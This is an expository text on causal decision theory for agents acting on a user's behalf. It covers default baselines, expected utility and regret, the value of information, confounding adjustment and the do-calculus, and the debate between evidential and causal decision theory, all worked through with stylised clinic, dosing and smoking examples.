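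Dawid uses the idle regime more narrowly than Richens and colleagues use do(∅). For him, it describes the people in the data, whose treatments somebody else chose. His decision-maker has a headache and compares taking aspirin with not taking it, but cannot leave the choice to a default. For Richens and colleagues, the user is in the idle regime if the agent does not act. The default policy must therefore describe what would happen to her, and it may differ from the policy behind the data.

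Suppose the survival rates come from a clinic that treats 30 per cent of patients, while the user attends one that treats 50 per cent. The rates may also apply at her clinic if the two clinics' patients are alike, but the weights P(a | x) do not. Her expected utility under the default is 0.65, but an analyst who also took the weights from the first clinic would get 0.59.

A third use of the device comes from research on causal bandits. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards, as with a row of slot machines, and in a causal bandit the options are interventions on a causal model. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Bandits with General Causal Models and Interventions*, write each variable as

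X_i = f_i(parents of X_i; a_i) + ε_i,

where the number a_i selects which version of the mechanism is in force. By convention, a_i = 0 selects the version that operates when nobody intervenes. Other values select other functions, which may still depend on the parents, so these are soft interventions. An intervention on the whole system is a list of such numbers, one for each variable, and a list of zeros is the null intervention.

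In the notation of Yan and colleagues, a_i = 0 means that nobody has intervened on the mechanism of X_i, and X_i itself may take any value. In the clinic example, by contrast, A = 0 means that the patient gets no treatment, and do(A = 0) is an intervention that can make her worse off.

The learner in a causal bandit can choose the null intervention in any round, and it is evaluated in the same way as any other intervention. The usual measure of performance is the shortfall from the best available intervention, not the gain over the null one. If half of patients get treatment 1 by default, do(treatment 1) has a shortfall of zero and do(∅) has a shortfall of 0.15. A learner that always left the default in place would therefore add 0.15 to its total shortfall in every round.

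### Choosing a baseline

The mathematics doesn't determine which default to use. Richens and colleagues suggest different defaults for different purposes. To measure a medicine's harm, one might compare it with a placebo. To decide whether a doctor was negligent, it is more natural to compare the doctor's decision with a standard clinical policy. Suppose a doctor gives the patient no treatment, but the guideline prescribes treatment 1. The change is zero if the default is no treatment and −0.30 if the default is the guideline.

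A placebo may not have the same effect as no treatment. Richens and colleagues use both terms for A = 0 in their two-treatment example, which causes no problem there because recovery depends only on the disease and the drugs. But if taking any tablet raised the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.55, treatment 1 would add 0.30 compared with no treatment and only 0.25 compared with a placebo. The first figure is relevant to a patient deciding whether to seek treatment, and the second measures the contribution of the drug's active ingredient.

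The right default can also depend on who the agent is. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor with a bystander. We expect a doctor to treat a sick patient but don't expect this of a bystander, so the natural default is treatment for the doctor and no treatment for the bystander. The patient's chance of survival is the same whichever of them leaves her untreated, but only the doctor makes her worse off relative to the default.

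In their other example, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. Bob's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. If Alice is merely an acquaintance, the default is that he gets no clubs, so her decision changes nothing. But if she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands over the clubs, so her decision lowers his utility by 1. Both stories have the same utility function and the same causal model, in which Bob has clubs only if Alice gives them to him.

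One could object that the moral conclusion comes entirely from the choice of default. We first decide that the clerk owes Bob the clubs and the acquaintance does not, and set the defaults to match. The calculation then finds a loss in the clerk's case and none in the acquaintance's, which is what we already believed. Richens and colleagues accept that the default in this example rests on a judgement about Alice's obligations, but they reply that the default is part of the question. Asking how much worse off Bob is than if Alice had given him the clubs is different from asking how much worse off he is than if she had followed her usual practice, and a causal model can answer either question.

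The reply works for the calculation itself. A statement such as "the drug adds 0.30" is incomplete until we know what the drug is compared with, even if no moral question arises. The ranking of actions for a given user also does not depend on the baseline, so an agent that only looks for the action with the highest expected utility does not need to settle what Alice owes Bob.

But the reply doesn't answer the objection when a rule depends on the sign of the change. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to lower the user's expected utility below its value under the default policy. The agent may then withhold treatment 1 if nobody gets treatment by default, but not if everyone gets it. The choice of default therefore determines which actions the rule permits, and we cannot justify that choice from the formula.

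Basing the default on what usually happens does not avoid the problem, because usual practice may be bad. In a clinic that neglects all its patients, a doctor who neglects one more makes no difference relative to usual practice. Measured against a guideline instead, the neglect is a loss of 0.30, but someone has to write and defend the guideline. The choice of default can also be abused. If treatment 1 is already the standard of care, the manufacturer of treatment 2 can truthfully advertise a gain of 0.30 over no treatment, even though switching a patient from the standard drug to the new one does not improve her chance of survival.

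## Choosing the action with the highest expected utility

An agent that serves the user can compute E[U_a | x] for every action open to it and take the one with the highest value:

a*(x) = argmax_a E[U_a | x].

Here argmax_a means the action that maximizes the expression. If several actions tie, any of them will do. In the clinic, with the burdens of treatment included, the rule selects treatment 1 for younger patients (0.83) and treatment 2 for older ones (0.70). Applying the rule separately in each context also gives the best average over all patients, because the average is a weighted sum with one term for each context, and each choice affects only the term for its own context.

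The baseline E[U | x] is the same for every action, so subtracting it does not change their ranking. An action that maximises the gain E[U_a | x] − E[U | x] therefore also maximises E[U_a | x].

### The link to treatment effects

Medical researchers often compare treatments by the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. This is the average outcome under a treatment minus the average outcome under a control, among patients in the same context:

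CATE(a, x) = E[Y_a | x] − E[Y_0 | x].

If the patient cares only about the outcome, so that U = y, E[U_a | x] equals E[Y_a | x]. The control term in the CATE does not depend on a, so the same action maximises both expected utility and the CATE, as Richens and colleagues point out. In the clinic both treatments have a CATE of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so they tie.

The two rules can disagree for other utility functions. When utility includes the burdens, treatment 1 is better than treatment 2 for the average patient, although both have the same effect on survival. The rules can also disagree when utility depends only on the outcome. Suppose one drug adds three years of life for certain, and another adds eight years for half of patients and nothing for the rest. The second drug has the larger average effect (four years against three), but a patient who wants above all to live two more years, to see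 her daughter graduate, should take the first. The rules agree again if we measure each drug's effect on her utility instead of on her years of life.

If utility is linear in the outcome, the best action depends only on the mean outcome of each action. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an example in which utility is the agent's decision plus a random term with mean zero, and another variable controls how widely that term varies. Changing this variable makes the utility more or less predictable but never changes which decision is best.

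### Lotteries, and a guarantee about the default

Could the agent do better by choosing at random? Suppose it takes action a with probability π(a | x), and write M(x) for the highest of the E[U_a | x]. The user's expected utility is then

Σ_a π(a | x) E[U_a | x] ≤ Σ_a π(a | x) M(x) = M(x).

The inequality holds because no E[U_a | x] exceeds M(x), and the last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1. A lottery therefore never has a higher expected utility than the best single action, and the two are equal only if every action the lottery might select is as good as the best one. For older patients, tossing a coin between treatment 1 (0.67) and treatment 2 (0.70) gives an expected utility of 0.685.

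There can still be good reasons to randomise. If the clinic has enough of a drug for only 30 of its 100 patients, and the patients are all alike, drawing lots does not lower expected utility and may be fairer than the alternatives. An agent that will face similar choices later may also accept a worse result now to learn from it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) defines the value of an intervention as its immediate utility plus the value of the information it brings, so the action with the highest immediate utility is not always the best choice.

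The same inequality gives a guarantee about the default policy. Suppose that the default selects actions using only the context x and chance that is independent of everything else that affects the user's outcome. The expected utility under the default is then a weighted average of the expected utilities of the separate actions, as we saw earlier, so

E[U | x] = Σ_a P(a | x) E[U_a | x] ≤ M(x).

The best action therefore does at least as well as the default in every context, and strictly better if the default ever selects a worse one. This requires the agent to be able to take any action the default might select, since otherwise M(x) could leave out the best of them. The guarantee is about averages, so an individual patient may still do worse than under the default.

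Whether an action is better than the default depends mostly on what information the default is assumed to use. If a doctor adjusts the treatment to something she can see and the agent cannot, leaving the choice to her may be better than any fixed action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives related examples in which the agent can set two variables, but the best action sets one and leaves the other to its usual mechanism. An agent that always sets both never reaches the best result.

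This cannot happen without hidden common causes. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) considers agents that can set at most m variables at once, and proves that if no variables share a hidden cause, some optimal action sets all m. This is because the first variable in causal order that the agent leaves alone has only fixed parents, so it varies only by independent chance. Leaving it alone is equivalent to drawing its value at random, and fixing it at its best value is at least as good. The agent can repeat this step until it has set m variables.

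### Regret

We can measure how bad a choice is by its regret, the shortfall from the best action:

R(a, x) = max_a′ E[U_a′ | x] − E[U_a | x].

Regret is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. For older patients it is 0.40 without treatment, 0.03 under treatment 1 and zero under treatment 2. For repeated problems, *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* uses cumulative regret, the total over all rounds. Giving treatment 1 to 100 older patients would give a cumulative regret of 3.

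This regret differs from the regret discussed earlier, which depends on how each patient would have responded to the other treatments. When patients care only about survival, treatment 1 has zero regret in the present sense, because no action chosen without more information about the patients has a higher survival rate.

If the guarantee's assumption holds, switching from the default to the best action raises expected utility by the default's average regret, Σ_a P(a | x) R(a, x). For example, this is the gain of 0.15 found earlier over a default that treats half of patients.

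To avoid regret in a fixed environment, the agent needs to know only which action is best, but it needs to know more if the environment may change. Suppose the share of robust patients, r, varies between clinics. Treatment 1 saves 1 − 0.4(1 − r) of patients and treatment 2 saves 0.8, so an agent without regret switches from treatment 2 to treatment 1 as r passes 0.5. Anyone who saw the switch could work out that resistance to treatment 1 is twice as common as the allergy.

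*Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that, for almost all decision problems that satisfy its assumptions, the optimal policies under a large set of changes to the environment determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. An agent that always chooses well after such changes must therefore have learned the causal model in some form. The proof assumes that we know the optimal policy for every change in the set. Nobody could collect such data in practice, but the result suggests that an agent without a good causal model will do worse than the optimal policy after some of the changes.

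### The value of observing more before acting

Treatments 1 and 2 each save 80 per cent of patients. Suppose that a test now reveals who is allergic to treatment 2. The allergy becomes part of the context, and the agent can choose separately for each group:

- The 80 per cent of patients without the allergy get treatment 2, and all of them recover.
- The 20 per cent with the allergy get treatment 1, and 80 per cent of them recover, because the allergy is independent of the other traits.

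Survival rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The value of the information is 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16.

In general, if Z is something that the agent could observe before acting, and that its action cannot affect, the value of observing it is

Σ_z P(z | x) max_a E[U_a | x, z] − max_a E[U_a | x].

In the first term the agent chooses after seeing z, and in the second it must make one choice for everybody. The difference cannot be negative, since the agent could ignore what it sees. It is zero if the same action is best for every z. The net value of the test is this difference minus the cost and risk of the test itself.

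We can compare tests for the three traits in the clinic when patients care only about survival:

| Trait revealed | Best choice if present | Best choice if absent | Survival | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| allergic to treatment 2 | treatment 1 (0.80) | treatment 2 (1.00) | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| resistant to treatment 1 | treatment 2 (0.80) | treatment 1 (1.00) | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| robust | treatment 1 (1.00) | treatment 2 (0.80) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

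These values cannot simply be added together. Once the agent knows whether a patient has the allergy, the other two tests have no value, because the 4 per cent of patients who still die would die whatever the agent did. But if the treatments are unpleasant, a test for robustness is still useful, because robust patients do not need treatment.

The robustness test perfectly predicts who would survive untreated, and the allergy test gives no information about it. Yet the allergy test is worth more. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, study this gap between predicting an outcome and improving it. They define the action value of a measurement M as

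E[u(Y^a*(M))] − E[u(Y)] − E[c(a*(M))].

Here a*(M) is the best action given the measurement M, Y^a*(M) is the outcome after that action, and c is the action's cost. The baseline is taking no action. To get the value of the information alone, we would also subtract what the agent could gain by acting without the measurement.

Their main example has two hidden conditions that must both hold for a good outcome. We can put it in terms of another of their examples, a college that wants its first-year students to return. A student returns only if she is academically prepared and has enough money. Suppose that each condition holds for 75 per cent of students, independently. The college can supply one of them, by tutoring or by financial aid, at a cost of 0.3 when a returning student is worth 1. It can ask one yes-or-no question about each student, and the formulas of Liu and colleagues then give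 these results:

| Question | Accuracy in predicting return | Action value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will she return if we do nothing? | 100% | 0.056 |
| Is she prepared? | 81% | 0.113 |
| Is she prepared but short of money? | 75% | 0.131 |

Ranking by action value reverses the ranking by accuracy. A perfect forecast identifies the 44 per cent of students who will leave, but the college does not know which kind of help they need. If it gives aid to all of them, it spends 0.4375 × 0.3 = 0.131 per enrolled student and retains an extra 18.75 per cent of enrolled students, for a net gain of 0.056. The answer to the third question identifies exactly the students whom aid would bring back, so the college wastes none of its spending.

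Liu and colleagues then consider any outcome that is a yes-or-no function of yes-or-no conditions. Suppose acting reduces utility by less than a good outcome increases it. A perfect forecast then has the highest possible action value only if some single action would produce a good outcome for everyone. Otherwise one can construct a better question that picks out only the people the planned action would help, whereas a bad forecast also covers people it would not help.

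The theorem compares the forecast with every possible question about the hidden conditions, including those that no available test can answer. A school choosing between a good forecast of drop-out and a poor diagnostic test may still do better with the forecast. A forecast can also help when combined with other information. In the college example, if no student lacked both conditions, the college could work out exactly what each student needs from knowing who will leave and who is prepared but short of money.

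### Choosing a dose

When actions form a continuous range, we can often find the best one with calculus. The model of aripiprazole used earlier comes from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*. They fitted a curve to each of five randomised trials and then pooled the curves. They measured improvement relative to placebo, so if U = y, a zero dose has expected utility 0 and the expected utility of any other dose is also its treatment effect:

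E[U_a] = 0.937a − 1.156 f(a),

f(a) = [a³ − 1.5(a − 10)₊³ + 0.5(a − 30)₊³] / 900.

The subscript + means that we replace a negative bracket with zero. The function f is a cubic spline, which joins cubic curves smoothly at chosen doses called knots (here 0, 10 and 30 mg a day). Expected utility changes with the dose at the rate 0.937 − 1.156 f′(a), where f′ is the slope of f. We can look for the maximum on each stretch:

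- Up to 10 mg, f′(a) = a²/300, which is at most 1/3. Each extra milligram therefore still adds at least 0.55 points.
- Between 10 and 30 mg, f′(a) = (−1.5a² + 90a − 450)/900. Setting the rate of change to zero gives a² − 60a + 786.3 = 0, and the solution in this range is a = 30 − √113.7, or about 19.3 mg.
- Above 30 mg, f′(a) = 1, so each extra milligram lowers expected utility by 0.22 points.

The rate of change is positive below 19.3 mg and negative above it, so the maximum is at this dose, where the average improvement is about 10.4 points.

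The curve is quite flat near its peak. Regret is 0.44 points at 15 mg and only 0.01 at 20 mg, though it rises to 2.31 at 10 mg and 1.56 at 30 mg. A small change in the utility function can therefore move the best dose a long way. If each milligram also imposed side effects as bad as 0.1 points of symptoms, the best dose would fall to about 17.1 mg. (The penalty for harm that Richens and colleagues propose also lowers the dose, for a different reason.)

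The location of the peak is also uncertain. Crippa and Orsini give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7.5 to 13.3 points for the maximum improvement, and their test for a decline above 20 mg was not statistically significant. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Furukawa, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis, suggests a lower dose. It pooled 12 aripiprazole studies with 3,228 participants, using a method that can include trials of a single dose against placebo. It found that the benefit levels off between 8 and 12 mg a day and that 10.2 mg achieves 95 per cent of the maximum. In the older model, 10 mg achieves only 78 per cent. With the knots placed elsewhere, the newer curve levelled off at doses ranging from 10 to 20 mg.

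The calculus is exact, but 19.3 mg is the best dose only in one fitted model with a utility function, U = y, that ignores side effects. If the newer curve is right, a patient on 19.3 mg takes nearly twice as much of the drug as she would at 10.2 mg, for at most a small further benefit. The calculation includes no penalty for the larger dose, although Furukawa and colleagues note that adverse events increase with dose.

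### Agents that maximise something else

Many agents do not aim at the user's utility. Richens and colleagues describe such an agent by a function J(a, x, y), which might represent costs, rewards or feedback from users. The agent then chooses

a_J(x) = argmax_a E[J_a | x].

We can still compute the user's expected utility by setting a to a_J(x), but this utility no longer affects which action the agent takes. The agent's choice may still be the best one for the user. If it is not, the user's regret is R(a_J(x), x).

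Suppose an insurer controls treatment in the clinic and wants only to minimise spending on drugs. It chooses no treatment, which gives the average patient an expected utility of 0.50. Treatment 1 would give her 0.75 with the burdens included, so her regret is 0.25. She is also worse off than under a default that gives treatment 1 to half of patients, which has an expected utility of 0.625. The guarantee that the best action does at least as well as the default does not protect her, because it now applies to the insurer's objective, J, rather than to her utility.

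Multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant, which may differ between contexts, preserves the ranking of actions, so these differences between J and U do no harm. An insurer that receives a fixed fee for each patient can ignore the fee when choosing a treatment, but a fee that depends on the treatment can change the choice. If the clinic earns a bonus worth 0.06 for prescribing treatment 2 and otherwise maximises the patient's utility, its score is 0.76 for treatment 2 and 0.75 for treatment 1. It then prescribes treatment 2 to the average patient, whose expected utility is 0.05 lower than with treatment 1.

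An objective can also differ from the user's utility because a designer wanted the agent to be cautious. In the earlier example of Alice and her AI assistant, Alice's investment returns $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Richens and colleagues consider an assistant that maximises the average return minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how strongly it avoids risk. When λ is small, the assistant multiplies her investment. Once λ exceeds about 0.0031, it cancels the investment and returns her $80. It never makes the trade that would add $10 for certain, because that trade leaves the existing variance in place. If Alice's utility is the money she receives, cancelling leaves her $30 worse off on average than the trade would have.

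An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies her investment by 20. This raises the average return to $2,000, with about a 16 per cent chance that she loses money. If a large loss would ruin her, her utility is not proportional to money, so this assistant is also maximising a J that differs from U.

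## Acting and observing give different expected utilities

To choose the best action, the agent needs E[U_a | x], the user's expected utility if the agent sets the action to a. Most everyday data, such as hospital records, instead give E[U | a, x], the average utility in cases where someone chose a. The two are equal only if the reasons for choosing a are related to the user's utility only through the action itself.

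### A clinic that treats its sickest patients

Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones. Treatment raises the recovery rate from 0.2 to 0.4 in severe cases and from 0.7 to 0.9 in mild ones. The patients care only about recovery, so U = y. The records of 1,000 patients then look like this:

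| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| severe | treated | 400 | 160 | 0.40 |
| severe | untreated | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| mild | treated | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| mild | untreated | 400 | 280 | 0.70 |

An analyst who ignores severity finds that 250 of the 500 treated patients recovered, compared with 300 of the 500 untreated patients. The conditional expected utility is therefore 0.50 with treatment and 0.60 without it, so treatment looks harmful even though it helps patients at both levels of severity.

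If the agent sets the treatment for everyone, half of the patients are severe whether it treats them all or none. Treating all of them gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and treating none gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. Under the default, 550 of the 1,000 patients recover, so E[U] = 0.55. We can get this last figure from the records without causal assumptions, as long as the default stays the same.

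The comparison is misleading because of confounding. Severity influences both who gets treated and who recovers, and 80 per cent of treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20 per cent of untreated patients. Without treatment, the treated patients would have recovered at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, which is 0.30 below the rate among the untreated. Treatment raises their rate by 0.20, so in the records it is still 0.10 lower than the untreated patients' rate.

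The conditional figures are still correct forecasts. An insurer who learns only that a patient got the treatment under the clinic's usual practice should expect her to recover with probability 0.50. But an agent that chose the action with the highest conditional expected utility would treat nobody, which would lower the recovery rate from 0.55 to 0.45, whereas treating everyone would raise it to 0.65.

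### Adjusting for the common cause

If the records include severity, we can correct the comparison. Write s for severity, and suppose that s and x contain everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(s, a, y | x) = P(s | x) P(a | s, x) P(y | a, s, x).

Under do(A = a), Pearl's rule removes the factor P(a | s, x), which describes how the doctors choose. This leaves

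P(s, y_a | x) = P(s | x) P(y | a, s, x).

Multiplying by the utility and adding up over y and s gives the adjustment formula:

E[U_a | x] = Σ_s P(s | x) E[U | a, s, x].

The conditional expected utility has almost the same form:

E[U | a, x] = Σ_s P(s | a, x) E[U | a, s, x].

The adjustment formula and ordinary conditioning differ only in the weight they give each level of severity. The adjustment formula uses how common that level is among all patients in context x, while ordinary conditioning uses how common it is among those who got action a. For treatment in the clinic, severe cases have a weight of 0.5 in the adjustment formula and 0.8 in ordinary conditioning.

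We can get the same answer by reweighting individual patients. We divide by P(a | s, x) to remove it, so each treated severe patient counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each treated mild patient counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 500 treated patients then represent all 1,000, and the number who recover is 160 × 1.25 + 90 × 5 = 650.

Both calculations require that some patients of each kind get each action. If the doctors treated every severe case, the records would contain no outcomes for untreated severe cases. A large weight is also a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. If only five severe patients went untreated, the estimate for half the population would depend on those five.

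Pearl shows that adjusting for the parents of A is always enough, provided that we have recorded them all. Once we know the action and the values of its direct causes, the other variables have the same distribution whether somebody set the action or merely observed it. We don't always need to adjust for every parent. If doctors also treat fewer patients when they are tired, and their tiredness affects recovery only through the treatment, we can leave tiredness out. In the earlier clinic that drew lots, the treatment had no observed parents, so acting and observing gave the same figures without adjustment. Randomized trials work for the same reason.

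The published version of *Counterfactual harm* writes the user's expected utility as E[U | a, x], the average of U(a, x, y) under P(y | a, x). This is valid there because Richens and colleagues assume no unobserved confounders, so P(y | a, x) equals P(y_a | x). If x includes severity, the formula gives the correct expected utilities for severe patients, 0.4 and 0.2. If x omits severity, maximizing the same formula leads to treating nobody, which lowers the average patient's expected utility by 0.20 compared with treating everyone.

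Richens and colleagues also write that expected utility can be evaluated from data alone, without the causal model. This too depends on the assumption that no hidden factor influences both treatment and recovery. That assumption is a claim about causes, and data on treatments and recoveries cannot confirm it.

### When severity is missing from the records

Even without severity, the records may be enough if they contain something else. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for turning a probability that involves do( ) into one that involves only observations:

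- We may drop an observation if it tells us nothing more about the outcome, given everything else that we have set or observed.
- We may replace setting a variable with observing it if the two are linked to the outcome only through the variable's own effects.
- We may drop an intervention if it has no effect on the outcome, given the rest.

To test whether a rule applies, one deletes certain arrows from the causal graph and checks for independence. Pearl proposed the rules in 1994 as "possibly complete", and proofs published in 2006 confirmed that they are complete. This means that if no sequence of the rules removes every do( ), no formula can recover the answer from the records and the graph alone.

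To see how the rules can help, suppose that the treatment works only by lowering a fever. The fever falls in 75 per cent of treated patients and 25 per cent of untreated ones, whatever the severity of the disease. Severe patients recover with probability 0.5 if the fever falls and 0.1 if it does not, and mild patients with probabilities 1.0 and 0.6. These numbers reproduce the recovery rates in the first table (for treated severe patients, 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4). Records that include the fever but not severity would show:

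| | Fever falls | Fever persists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| treated | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| untreated | 0.9 | 0.5 |

We can now work out the effect of treatment in two stages, a method called front-door adjustment. Nothing influences both the treatment and the fever, so the second rule lets us take the effect of treatment on fever directly from the records. Fever and recovery have a hidden link that runs from the fever back through the treatment to severity and on to recovery, but adjusting for treatment blocks it. Half of the patients are treated, so lowering everyone's fever would give a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, and leaving it high would give 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. Combining the stages gives a recovery rate of 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.65 if everyone is treated and 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.45 if nobody is. These answers are correct even though the calculation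 doesn't use severity.

The result depends heavily on the graph. If the treatment also helped other than through the fever, or if severe disease made fevers harder to lower, the formula would give a wrong answer with no sign of the error. It would also be wrong to handle the fever like severity and compare treated and untreated patients whose fevers behaved alike. In that comparison, the treated do worse by 0.30 in both columns of the table.

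If the records contain neither severity nor the fever, we can only find bounds. Write 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. The expected utility of treating everyone is

E[U_1] = P(A = 1) E[U | A = 1] + P(A = 0) E[U_1 | A = 0].

The first term is 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25. The second depends on the recovery rate that untreated patients would have had with treatment. Nobody observed that rate, and it could be anything from 0 to 1, so E[U_1] lies between 0.25 and 0.75. By the same reasoning, E[U_0] lies between 0.30 and 0.80, and the effect of treatment lies between −0.55 and +0.45. With two actions and utilities between 0 and 1, the range for the effect always has width 1 and includes zero. Without further assumptions, records like these therefore cannot show which action is better, however many patients they cover.

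Weak assumptions can narrow the range considerably. For example, we may know that the doctors tend to treat sicker patients, meaning that the treated group would do no better than the untreated group if both got the same action. Then E[U_1] is at least 0.50 and E[U_0] is at most 0.60, so the effect is at least −0.10, which is the misleading figure from the raw records. If we also know that the treatment never prevents a recovery, the effect cannot be negative, but this follows from the assumption alone, whatever the data.

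### Evidential and causal expected utility

The clinic's data described other people's choices. Decision theorists have disagreed for decades about whether an agent making its own choice should count its action as evidence about things that the action cannot affect.

The usual test case is an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause lung cancer. A gene makes people more likely to smoke and, separately, more likely to get cancer. Reuben Stern calls this case Big Tobacco's Dream in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*; older versions use a lesion instead of a gene. Suppose that half the population has the gene, that 80 per cent of people with it smoke, and that 20 per cent of people without it do. The chance of cancer is 0.5 with the gene and 0.1 without it. A woman who does not know whether she has the gene is deciding whether to smoke. She would enjoy smoking, which adds 0.1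 to her utility, while cancer subtracts 1.

Evidential decision theory uses the conditional expected utility, Σ_y P(y | a) U(a, y). If she smokes, she probably has the gene, so her chance of cancer given that she smokes is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. Given that she abstains, it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Causal decision theory, in the form used here, replaces P(y | a) with P(y_a). Her choice cannot change her genes, so this gives a 0.30 chance of cancer whether or not she smokes.

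| | Smoke | Abstain | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| evidential | 0.1 − 0.42 = −0.32 | −0.18 | abstain |
| causal | 0.1 − 0.30 = −0.20 | −0.30 | smoke |

The causal theorist argues that smoking makes the agent better off by 0.1 whether or not she has the gene. The evidential theorist replies that people who abstain are better off on average in this world, and that she should want to be one of them.

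### Is a choice an intervention?

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of this debate is misplaced. They held that both camps can maximize conditional expected utility and disagree only about what to condition on. One can condition on the event that the woman smokes, or on an event I, an action of hers that brings about her smoking from outside the usual causes. The event I is independent of the gene, so conditioning on it leaves her chance of cancer at 0.30. The causal recommendation follows if she regards her decision as an intervention, and the evidential one if she regards it as a product of her genes and habits. Glymour and Meek take no stand on how she should regard it.

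Pearl's paper of the same year provides a method for this: it computes the effect of an intervention by conditioning on an added variable that is either "idle" or sets the action. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, likewise argues that we can treat probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. *Structural Decision Theory* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2021) instead builds on Pearl's later definition, under which do(A = a) modifies the model itself. E[U_a | x] uses this definition, which requires no extra event and doesn't require the agent to assign a probability to the possibility that it is intervening.

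Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises two objections to conditioning on an intervention. First, if the gene and other earlier causes completely determine whether the woman smokes, her model contains no outside cause of smoking for her to condition on. Yet she still has a decision to make, as does a robot whose program determines everything it does. Second, even if there is an outside cause, it may not be her choice. For example, random electrical fluctuations in her muscles could count as an intervention in the technical sense.

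One reply is that only a choice independent of the earlier causes is a genuine choice, and that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. As Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices*, this implies that a person who knows that others can predict her decision should be fairly confident that she is not making a genuine choice, but should decide as though she were. That seems a serious drawback in a decision rule. We can avoid it by treating do(A = a) as a way of comparing options rather than as a description of how the decision comes about. We then calculate what would follow from each action if we held fixed everything that the action does not affect, and the actual decision may have any number of causes. This answers Schwarz's objections, but it does not persuade an evidentialist that this is the right comparison.

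A more technical problem arises if the agent is unsure which causal model is true. Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) proposes a variant of David Lewis's causal decision theory that deals with it. Schwarz works through an example in which an intervention I has no effect on a good outcome O. I and O each have a 0.9 chance of occurring under hypothesis H1 and a 0.1 chance under H2, and they are independent under both. The agent considers the hypotheses equally likely. If I occurs, the probability of H1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of O rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If I does not occur, the probability of O falls to 0.18. An agent that conditions on its interventions would therefore choose I to bring about O, despite being certain that I has no effect on O.

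Stern's remedy is to calculate the expected utility within each causal model and then average, using the probabilities that the agent gave to the models before considering the action:

Σ_K P(K) E_K[U_a | x],

where K runs over the models and E_K is the average according to model K. In the example both options now give O a probability of 0.5. An agent that is uncertain about its causal model can use the same formula for a user's utility.

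Schwarz first thought that this made interventions redundant. In the smoking case, we could treat "she has the gene" and "she does not" as separate hypotheses. Within each, learning that she smokes doesn't change the probability of cancer, so ordinary conditioning gives the causal answer. But if we use a single model in which the gene has a probability of 0.5, ordinary conditioning gives the evidential answer of −0.32 for smoking. So we can drop interventions only if each hypothesis fixes every common cause. Schwarz later wrote in *IDT again* that Stern had convinced him that things were "not so easy".

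Stern has since tried to rescue Glymour and Meek's idea of a single rule, calling his earlier rejection of it somewhat hasty. *The Chances of Choices* proposes that in a genuine choice every option has the same objective chance. In Schwarz's example, the chance of I would then be 0.5 under both hypotheses, so choosing I would be no evidence for either, and the probability of O would stay at 0.5. Stern finds this view of choice attractive but does not claim to have established it.

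### Evidence about the results of a choice

Causal theorists face a further difficulty when the agent already has information about something its action will affect. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2015) extends the interventionist approach to such "exotic" cases, which involve crystal balls or time travel. Hitchcock applies the intervention first and then conditions on the information. Suppose that smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs, and that a reliable oracle tells a woman that her lungs will blacken. On this method, smoking does not lower her expected health, because her lungs will be black whether or not she smokes.

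Stern shows that Hitchcock's method can go wrong, using Nevin Climenhaga's example. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random, break down the door if it is still standing, and steal what he can. A woman sees in her crystal ball that her front door will be down tomorrow. She could kick it down herself. Suppose kicking it down lowers her utility by 0.01, a burglary lowers it by 1, and nothing else could break the door. If she does not kick it down, the burglar must break it down, so her expected utility is −1. If she does, the chance of a burglary is only 1 in 1,000, and her expected utility is −0.011. By Hitchcock's method, she should therefore kick the door down, although this has no influence on which house the burglar picks.

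The correlation appears because the kick and the burglar can both break the door. Two independent causes become correlated once we know that their common effect has occurred, because one makes the other less necessary as an explanation. (Adjusting for a common effect can create confounding for the same reason.) Stern proposes that the agent should update as if something outside the model had broken the door. The chance of a burglary then stays at 1 in 1,000, and she leaves the door alone, with an expected utility of −0.001. Stern says causal decision theory should recommend this, but leaves open whether the recommendation is right.

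### Knowing one's own motives

Some evidentialists deny that their theory implies that the woman in the smoking case should abstain. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and she can tell whether she has that desire. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, and Stern cites Ellery Eells and Huw Price as prominent defenders.

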